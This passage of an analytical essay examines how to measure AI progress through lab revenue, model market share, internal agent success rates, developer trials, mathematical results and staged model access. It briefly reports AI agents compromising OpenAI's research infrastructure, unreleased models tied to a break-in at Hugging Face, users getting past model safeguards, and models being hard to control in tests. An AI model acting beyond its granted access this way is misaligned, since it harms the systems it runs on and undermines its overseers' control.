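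OpenAI's position is less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it spent about $2.80 for every dollar it earned. That spending includes stock given to employees as well as the cost of running the company, so the loss doesn't show whether OpenAI loses money on its paying customers.

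Subsidies also distort usage more reliably than revenue. A price cut always makes tokens cheaper to use, but it raises revenue only if customers buy enough extra tokens to more than offset the lower price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 1% price cut increases a model's share of tokens by only about 0.7%, which would reduce its revenue. They suspect that the true response is larger, but a deep discount is still an expensive way to inflate revenue.

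Another objection is that AI companies' money circulates among the same few companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reported accounts in which OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. These payments can make cloud companies' growth look healthier than final demand justifies. But they are costs for OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't raise the revenue that Todd's argument relies on.

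Spending by AI start-ups is more of a problem. Suppose a company sells a coding tool for $100 a month and pays Anthropic $80 for tokens. An analyst who adds up both companies' revenue counts $180, although the user paid only $100. If the tool has hardly any paying users and investors cover the bill, Anthropic still reports $80. A comment in the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that the growth in revenue so far would also fit an investment bubble, or a set of narrow but profitable applications. Headline revenue can't rule out either, though anyone who favours the bubble explanation has to explain why many ordinary businesses pay by the token.

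Limited computing power can hold revenue down even as demand and capability rise. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain its early 2026 growth because there was too little computing power to serve that many customers. Chip production limits revenue as well as the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that once the leading developers hold most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on how many more the world produces. Developers can partly offset this limit by raising prices or serving each customer more efficiently. Otherwise, revenue growth would slow for reasons unrelated to the models.

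### When the total speeds up but no company does

A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival. Adding the two companies' revenues together removes that effect, but the combined growth rate can rise even when neither company's does. Suppose one firm has revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows about 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

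| Year | Larger firm ($ billion) | Smaller firm ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

The total speeds up every year although neither firm does. Its growth G is an average of the two firms' growth, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year:

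G = s × 10 + (1 − s) × 3.5

Here s is the faster firm's share, which rises from 9% to 22% to 45%, so the average moves closer to 10 each year.

Todd describes the real market similarly, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. But the mix effect explains only about a quarter of the acceleration in 2026. You and Bye's figures imply that in 2025 Anthropic grew ninefold, from $1 billion to $9 billion, and OpenAI about 3.8-fold, from $5.5 billion to $21 billion. Anthropic began 2026 with 30% of the total. If both had kept growing at their 2025 rates, the total would have grown 5.4-fold, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. It was actually growing 7.5-fold. The rest of the acceleration came from faster growth at Anthropic, whose run rate reached $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI grew slightly more slowly than the year before.

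The cause suggested by You and Bye is that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. They compare this to ChatGPT, which turned a niche technology into a mass product. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate above $1 billion in 2023, then its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If coding agents follow the same course, revenue growth will jump and then fall back, even if the models improve at a steady pace.

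### Anthropic's third quarter

Growth did slow, at least at Anthropic. The company published its third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), a document for investors ahead of its planned share sale. Quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The table uses the exact revenue figures that the research firm Sacra took from the filing, except for the two quarters of 2025, which are calculated from the growth rates and annual totals. The last column shows the annual growth if each quarter's rate continued for a year.

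| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Increase ($ billion) | Growth | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | | | |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 48% | 4.8-fold |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 132% | 29-fold |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 144% | 35-fold |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 47% | 4.7-fold |

Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and revenue rose by fewer dollars than it had in the second. But the 47% growth rate was almost exactly that of late 2025, before the boom in coding agents, when the company was less than an eighth as large.

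The latest months may have been weaker than the quarterly figure suggests, because growth in quarterly revenue partly reflects increases that happened during the previous quarter. If a company earns $3 billion, $4 billion and $5 billion in three successive months and then $5 billion in each of the next three, its quarterly revenue rises by 25% although growth has stopped. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, which is 23% in about three months, equivalent to 2.3-fold growth over a year.

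Price cuts explain little of this. Anthropic says lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. The company also doesn't seem to have run out of customers, since it bought expensive computing power at short notice, worth $5 billion according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A company with idle machines would have had no reason to buy more, although some of the computing may have gone to research.

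Competition probably explains more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that customers disliked three Claude Opus models in a row, that Anthropic's data retention terms made Claude Fable harder to adopt, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. (Mowshowitz also mentions claims that business use dips in the summer, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.) OpenAI's figures are consistent with customers moving to OpenAI. Its second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $27 billion a year, while You and Bye put its August run rate at over $40 billion. Some of that gap may be due to how OpenAI calculates its run rate.

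If this is right, Anthropic's sales slowed partly because a competitor's model got better. Astra set a new ECI record, so the public frontier advanced even as sales slowed at Anthropic, which had been leading it. A company's revenue depends on how its models compare with the alternatives, so it can fall because of a strong rival as well as a plateau in the company's own research.

The third quarter weakens the case that AI revenue growth had permanently sped up. In the spring, Todd proposed watching whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI, or slow towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold growth. Anthropic's rate in the third quarter was 4.7-fold, much closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic also told investors not to expect comparable growth in the future. But if both companies settle at around fourfold, AI revenue will be growing about as fast as in 2024 and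 2025, when models were improving quickly.

### Do customers still want the newest models?

Revenue would be a much weaker measure of capability if buyers stopped caring about better models. In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that the most advanced models were becoming less attractive to the programmers who build products on them. Older and cheaper models are now good enough for many of those products.

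In Zhang and colleagues' data from the same period, customers left older models quickly. They followed 62 models that were among the most capable tenth on the market when they arrived on OpenRouter. They measured each model's share of revenue from its fourth week onwards, to exclude the weeks when developers are still trying it out. The typical model lost half of its share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. A year later it had about 4% left.

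Models don't get worse, and their prices rarely change, so their losses must come from the other models on sale. But Zhang and colleagues couldn't prove this from the timing of competing releases, because a model's share fell about as much in the few months without a comparable release as in months with one. They looked instead at which models gained the lost share, and found that about four fifths went to newer models from other companies. Between a tenth and a third went to the same company's newer models, depending on how they modelled customers' choices.

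Their explanation is a simple formula. If s is a model's share and g is the average yearly improvement in the alternatives, weighted by their shares, then

yearly change in ln s = −θ × g

The estimated value of θ is about 2.74 when capability is measured in standard deviations across models. If the alternatives improve by one standard deviation and a model stays the same, its share falls to e^(−2.74), or about a fifteenth, of its earlier level. A 96% fall in share over a year implies that the alternatives improved by roughly 1.2 standard deviations. On average, the formula also matched the rates of decline in 12 kinds of use, such as programming and translation.

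This conflicts with *The Information*'s account less than it seems to. A newer model that takes customers from an older one may be cheaper rather than the strongest available. An older model could also lose nearly all of its share and still earn about as much as before, because OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened to the typical leading model that was still on sale after a year.

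Prices give a rough idea of how customers balance quality against cost. The price of a fixed level of capability fell by 71% a year, so customers who wanted only last year's quality could have cut the price they paid per token by that much. The average price they actually paid per token fell by only 17% a year. On a logarithmic scale, they took about 15% of the improvement as lower prices and the other 85% as better models. These figures are averages over more than two and a half years, so a recent shift towards cheaper models might not show up in them.

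OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical. They can switch models by changing one line of text, and large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data. A bank that has spent months testing a model will probably keep it longer. Users of a chatbot app may move even faster than OpenRouter's customers, because the company usually makes the newest model the default on release day, so the model gains users who didn't choose it.

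### Why "good enough" demand can flatten

How quickly customers abandon a model depends heavily on what they use it for. A leading model's share on OpenRouter halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, where people use a model to act out characters. Zhang and colleagues found no decline in translation.

For example, suppose a correct translation of a short message is worth 10 cents. An old model translates 98% of messages correctly and costs 0.2 cents per message, while a new one translates 99% correctly and costs 2 cents. The extra accuracy is worth 0.1 cents per message but costs an extra 1.8 cents, so the customer keeps the old model. Now suppose a successful programming job is worth $200. The old model succeeds half the time and costs $1 per job, while the new one succeeds 70% of the time and costs $10. The improvement is worth $40 per job and costs an extra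 $9, so the customer switches.

As models improve, more jobs become like the translation job. A model that gets 99.9% of messages right would be an impressive technical achievement, but this customer still wouldn't pay 2 cents for it. Spending on such jobs can shrink, because the same quality gets cheaper every year. If a company spends $1 million a year on translation and the price falls by 71%, it will spend $290,000 the next year unless it translates more.

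Demand for the strongest models depends on how many valuable jobs older models often fail at. Demand can flatten while capability rises if the latest improvements are in abilities few customers need. It can also jump after a small improvement that makes a new kind of work possible, as seems to have happened with coding agents.

Programming is the most important use to watch, and it accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter sorts by category. If leading models began to hold their share of programming tokens for months, as they do in role-play, new models might have stopped improving at programming, or older ones might already do most of what programmers want. Sales figures would look the same in both cases, so only a test hard enough to separate the models could distinguish between these explanations.

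## Performance on real work and in science

People use AI to get outcomes such as finished research, saved working hours or a proved theorem, and other indicators matter mainly because they might predict these outcomes. Revenue, for example, is the same whether the million tokens a customer pays for produce a working program or a useless one. However, evidence about outcomes is the slowest to arrive, so it often reflects the models of a year ago.

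### Why outcomes lag behind capability

Before a better model has much effect, people have to adopt it, reorganise their work around it and check what it produces. Suppose a bank tests a new model for three months, spends six months changing its procedures, and then needs three months of results to see whether anything has improved. By then the model is a year old. OpenAI noticed a similar delay on a larger scale. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "not much about the world changed" when computers became able to pass for human in conversation, a milestone people had discussed for decades.

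A constant delay doesn't change the measured pace, but a shrinking one makes progress look faster than it was, as with the release dates in OpenAI's loss record.

The parts of a job that AI can't do also hold back the effect. If AI makes a share f of a job k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did that half 100 times as fast, the whole job would go only about 2.0 times as fast, so a large technical advance would have little effect on overall speed. But if AI learned to do 90% of the job ten times as fast, the whole job would go more than five times as fast.

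OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that AI researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and add it to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. As agents take over some steps, researchers spend more of their effort on the steps that agents do badly.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish their work

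Some of the most direct evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). OpenAI estimated how often coding agents, without human help, finished the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. The table shows the results as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

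| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which of the researchers' agent sessions had succeeded, and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, so success rates from the two reports shouldn't be combined into one series.

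These tasks are more realistic than a benchmark because researchers needed them done. But the researchers also chose which tasks to give to agents, and EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that those choices may have changed. The same agents will have a higher success rate if people learn what agents are good at, and a lower one if people come to trust them with harder work.

The effect could be large, because success varies widely by kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. If a team gave its agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this problem,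 because tasks of the same length can be of different kinds.

The choice of tasks may have hidden agents' progress. In the September report, OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, although high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. If that shift continued, agents improved more than the success rates suggest. But monitoring also grew notably, and if it is as easy for agents as the later figures indicate, it raised the average success rate.

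Counting only unaided successes leaves out a lot of useful work. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction.

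Researchers now use the agents much more. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. These figures measure effort, so a failed eight-hour run counts as much as a successful one. A drop in requests for help is somewhat better evidence of results. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

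In interviews in the November report, researchers complained about agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. This fits the view that AI did not start the faster decline in OpenAI's pretraining loss but contributed to it later.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The measure doesn't show how often Claude fails, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates.

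### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam, a science-fiction author who also writes about technology, argues that agents do far worse on this kind of work than benchmark trends imply. Naam's comparison uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google on Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

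The extrapolated horizons come from converting a model's ECI score into hours on METR's scale. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's success rates give a similar answer. METR's S-curve relates success to the logarithm of task length, so two success rates are enough to fix it. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two groups, the curve gives these horizons:

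| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's and grew slowly, as Naam also finds for June to October. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not far from METR's four. Whether performance on real work is falling behind the benchmark trend therefore depends on the success rate used.

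The 50% horizon is more reliable than the 80% horizon. None of the four success rates is above 46%, so estimating the 80% horizon requires extending the curve from tasks that take hours to tasks that take a quarter of an hour. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Success rates on tasks that take 10 to 30 minutes would make the 80% horizon much more reliable.

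OpenAI's security restrictions may also have affected results in the months Naam compares. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. From 7 August, it allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments. If researchers gave some tasks to weaker models as a result, or if agents had less access to what they needed, success would have grown more slowly for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities.

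One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, and this is partly justified. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, in February, was 63 minutes. If the 80% horizon had doubled every four months from there, it would have reached about three and a half hours by 1 September, but the conversion gives nearly eight times as much. The gap with OpenAI's internal horizon would then be about 17-fold instead of 133-fold. That is still large, but most of the original difference would come from the conversion rather than from METR's measurements.

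Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google are a poor guide to the best agents. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, since the best model on 1 September may have been Anthropic's. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam calculated that one by comparing each company's internal result with the benchmark estimate for the same model. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable success rates and for requiring METR to redact the most compelling evidence from METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

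The third objection is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was wrong. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. Given the slope of the October curve, this makes the 80% horizon about eight times shorter but shortens the 50% horizon by less than half. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a highly capable agent would have no 80% horizon.

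Impossible tasks can also make progress look slower. As agents improve, their success rate on shorter tasks levels off just below 100%, while their success rate on longer tasks keeps rising. The curve fitted to success against task length therefore flattens, and the task length at which it predicts 80% success hardly changes. The March and October figures show this kind of flattening, though a real lack of reliability would produce it too. The researchers who set the tasks could check a sample of the failed ones to see which explanation is right.

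Naam's evidence is therefore much stronger on the level of real-work performance than on its pace of improvement. A benchmark horizon of several hours greatly overstates the length of task that an agent can reliably finish at work. But if the gap stayed fixed at 33-fold, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months and improve at the same rate. In the present data, the gap widens at 80% success but hardly at 50%.

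In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" but criticizes the idea that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Naam estimates that the effect of better AI on AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger for the process to sustain itself.

### Trials with software developers

In controlled trials, researchers decide at random when people may use AI, which avoids the problem of changing tasks. In METR's first trial, in 2025, 16 experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

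The trial used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys. In OpenAI's November report, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI. Researchers evidently value the agents highly, but they could be wrong about how much faster the agents make them.

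METR repeated the trial with newer models and reported in early 2026 that AI now seemed to speed developers up materially. But METR acknowledged that its method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to work without it. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than in its raw data.

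For example, suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others, saving 25% of the time overall. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the measured saving is only 17%. If the developer withholds all of them, the measured saving is zero. The bias tends to grow as AI improves, because developers give up more time by working without it. A series of such trials could show a slowdown while the real benefit was increasing.

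Many developers also now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer can finish one task in an hour and a half without AI, or three tasks side by side in two hours with it. When each task is timed separately, it appears to take a third longer with AI, even though the three together take less than half the time they would without it. METR has been looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of the records coding agents leave.

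The two trials suggest that AI became more useful to developers within about a year. Better models probably explain much of the change, but developers had also had more time to learn the tools. METR's raw data aren't reliable enough to show how large the improvement was.

The time AI saves also depends on how much people have to fix afterwards. In March 2026, METR reported that many AI solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, would not be accepted into the project. If a solution saves a developer two hours but takes an hour to clean up, the net saving is one hour.

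### Paid projects and national output

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do paid freelance work from start to finish. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and product design. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

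The 2.5% baseline predates more than a year of new releases. It also lies at the flat bottom of the S-curve, where an improvement that would raise a score from 50% to 73% raises this one only to 6.5%. Scores on such a test could stay low through years of steady progress and then rise quickly, even if the pace of progress never changed.

National productivity is even less sensitive. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for about 4% of their working week. If everyone in an economy used AI that much and it cut the time needed for that work by a third, output per hour would rise by a little over 1%. Spread over two years, that would add less than 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often changes by more than a point from one year to the next. More than 80% of the firms surveyed reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment over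 the previous three years, though they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

The lack of a visible effect is what one would expect from such light use, however capable the models were. It is evidence against the claim that AI had already transformed the economy, but very weak evidence about how fast the models are improving. If hours of use doubled every year, the same calculation would give a gain of more than 5% after two more years, which economists could hardly miss, even if the models did not improve.

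### Solved problems in mathematics

New results in mathematics reach the public much faster than economic effects, because a proof doesn't depend on companies reorganising first. A problem also stays open until someone solves it, so a model that gets nine tenths of the way through a proof often has the same record as one that never started.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. Many of the proofs came with formal versions that a computer can check line by line. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. The company revised fourteen more manuscripts that day and made further corrections later in the month.

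Counting papers is a poor way to measure progress. The three manuscripts were withdrawn because of one mistake, so they were not three independent achievements. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step, which makes formal proofs much better evidence than informal ones. Human mathematicians still need to check that the formal statement captures the problem people cared about, and to judge whether the result matters.

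A new proof can show clearly that AI has improved if earlier models tried the same problem under similar conditions and failed. A series of proofs is much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems whose difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A model can solve every problem up to its own level, which starts at 5 and rises by one unit a year.

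| Year | Level | Problems solved so far | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | |
| 1 | 6 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 67 | 44 |
| 3 | 8 | 159 | 92 |
| 4 | 9 | 309 | 150 |
| 5 | 10 | 500 | 191 |
| 6 | 11 | 691 | 191 |
| 7 | 12 | 841 | 150 |

The yearly count of new results grows elevenfold in four years and then begins to fall, even though the model improves at the same pace throughout. An observer might conclude that AI's ability was surging in year 3 and that progress was slowing in year 7. Steady progress can therefore produce both a surge in new results and a later decline. Mathematicians can also pose new problems, which would keep the count high for longer.

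The number of results also depends on how much effort a company puts in. If a model has a one in a hundred chance of solving each of many similar problems, a company that tries 100 of them can expect one success, and a company that tries 1,000 can expect ten. Repeated attempts at the same problem also raise the chance of solving it. A company that uses ten times as much computing on mathematics will announce more results even with last year's model. Unless it reports how many problems it tried, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the company used more computing.

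Companies rarely publish such a list of failures. In 2025, when OpenAI published examples of GPT-5 helping with scientific research, it called them "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample. It listed invented citations and plausible but false proofs among the model's faults. Each example can still be a real achievement. But if a company publishes its ten best cases every year, those cases will get better when the models improve, when more scientists use them, or when the company searches harder.

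The timing of announcements can also distort the apparent pace. A company may release several months of results on one day, making them look like a single leap. The problems it chooses may also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. A biologist who waits two years for an experiment can't give a model the thousands of quick corrections it gets from a proof checker.

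Researchers could use solved problems to measure the pace of progress if they chose a list of open problems in advance, gave every model the same amount of computing and reported every attempt. They would also need to run older models on the problems that newer ones had solved. If last year's model could solve half of those problems with the same amount of computing, then about half of this year's apparent progress came from using more computing. The older models would have to have been trained before the solutions appeared, since otherwise they might just reproduce a proof from their training data.

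## Who can use the strongest models, and when

A researcher has to be able to run both a new model and an old one to compare them, and the newest models reach different people at very different times. The access lag is the time between a developer having a capability and a given group being able to use it. It is close to zero for the developer's own staff. People who learn about AI from academic journals may be reading about models nearly two years old.

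### Seven levels of access

The table lists the groups in roughly the order they get a new model. Contracts differ, so it shows only the usual pattern.

| Group | What they can observe | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Unreleased models, internal scores, failed experiments | What the company approves |
| Evaluators under agreement | An unreleased model for a limited time, sometimes internal data | A report, perhaps with redactions |
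| Chosen partners | A restricted model at work on their own problems | Results of that work, within their contract |
| Vetted professionals | Abilities that the public version blocks, in one field | Much the same as partners |
| Paying users | The strongest released model, with safeguards | Whatever they find |
| Free users | Often a weaker model, or a few requests to a strong one | Whatever they find |
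| Academic researchers | The models they had access to when they ran their tests | A paper, often many months later |

Employees have the most access to the strongest models but are the least free to discuss them, so much of what they know reaches the public anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, but readers cannot check how large the gap is.

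Evaluators can quantify claims about a model's capabilities, but only within the access they get. METR's later assessments of Anthropic's models relied mostly on the company's own information. A company can also require redactions, as Anthropic did with METR. Paying users are the first who can test a model as they like and publish all their results, so independent comparisons mostly start at general release.

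### How Claude Mythos Preview reached the public

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon in March 2026, so the model existed by then. The public learned of it that month through a data leak, which Fortune (2026) first reported.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and limited it to Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists it as a "gated research preview" that gives priority to defensive cybersecurity. The first group had roughly 50 members. According to Build Fast with AI, 12 were founding partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and the rest built or maintained critical software. Anthropic promised the group $100 million in usage credits.

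The programme was large for a security project but tiny compared with ordinary use of AI. LLM Reference's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the credits would buy at most 4 trillion tokens, about as many as the marketplace OpenRouter handled every four hours in October.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The number of flaws shows that the model was useful, but judging how much better it was than its predecessors would require knowing how many of the same flaws an older model would have found.

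A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Fable models have the abilities of the Mythos class, but safeguards block or limit those abilities in risky areas. Most of what Mythos Preview could do therefore became generally available nine weeks after that model was announced, and at least ten weeks after it was built.

Later in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to both new models after reports that users had got past their safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks and then restored access gradually. Anyone who hadn't tried Fable 5 in its first days had to wait until late June at the earliest.

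The hacking abilities that first worried Anthropic are still not on general sale, almost eight months after the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for the current version through two verification programmes. Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, uses the same underlying model. The two score 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific work, and the difference comes from tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. A paying user therefore now has nearly the same model as a vetted user for most purposes, but a much weaker one for cybersecurity and some biology.

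### An OpenAI model known by its proofs

OpenAI's clearest case of delayed access is the internal model behind the mathematical results it published on 6 October. Seven weeks later, Mills said that the model that had helped produce hundreds of OpenAI's proofs was still unreleased. The public had therefore been without access for at least seven weeks.

Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they could not question the model or see how it handled anything other than mathematics. The same is true of the unreleased research version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

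Outsiders also learn about unreleased models through safety incidents. Mills attributes several of the industry's most serious incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders thus tend to hear about an internal model when it does something extraordinary or alarming, which is not a good guide to its typical performance.

### Why companies hold models back

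Concern about misuse was the main reason for limiting access to Mythos Preview. A model that finds flaws in the software of banks and hospitals helps attackers as much as defenders. If both get it on the same day, attackers can use a flaw immediately, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Giving defenders the model a few months early makes up for some of that disadvantage.

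By November the worry had widened to include what the models might do on their own, as well as what users might do with them. According to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the newest internal models could be released safely, partly because the models had been so hard to control in tests. Some wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use. But the companies would still be running those models on their own systems, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

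Computing shortages and cost can have the same effect, although they are harder to document. Suppose a company has enough chips to answer 100 million requests a day with its old model, and its new model needs five times as much computing per request. With the new model alone, it could answer only 20 million. It may prefer to sell the new model at a high price to a few customers until it has more chips or a cheaper version. Anthropic's prices are consistent with this kind of barrier falling over time. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, 68% less than Mythos Preview cost in April. However, some of the cut may reflect competition rather than a lower cost of running the model.

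Competition mostly pushes companies to release sooner. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one holds a model back for long, a rival may start selling something similar. But releasing a model also lets competitors train their own models on its answers, a method known as distillation. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that Chinese companies began to fall behind when Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If so, holding a model back also has commercial value, and a company that cites safety as its reason may have commercial reasons too.

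### Anthropic's two pauses

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also announced that the company had separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

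Until the release pause ends, Fable 5.2 will probably remain the strongest Anthropic model that anyone can buy, even if the company has something better. The training delay holds back even the models inside the company. The public would not normally notice that until months later, when the delayed model would have come out.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve alignment (getting the model to act as people intend). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

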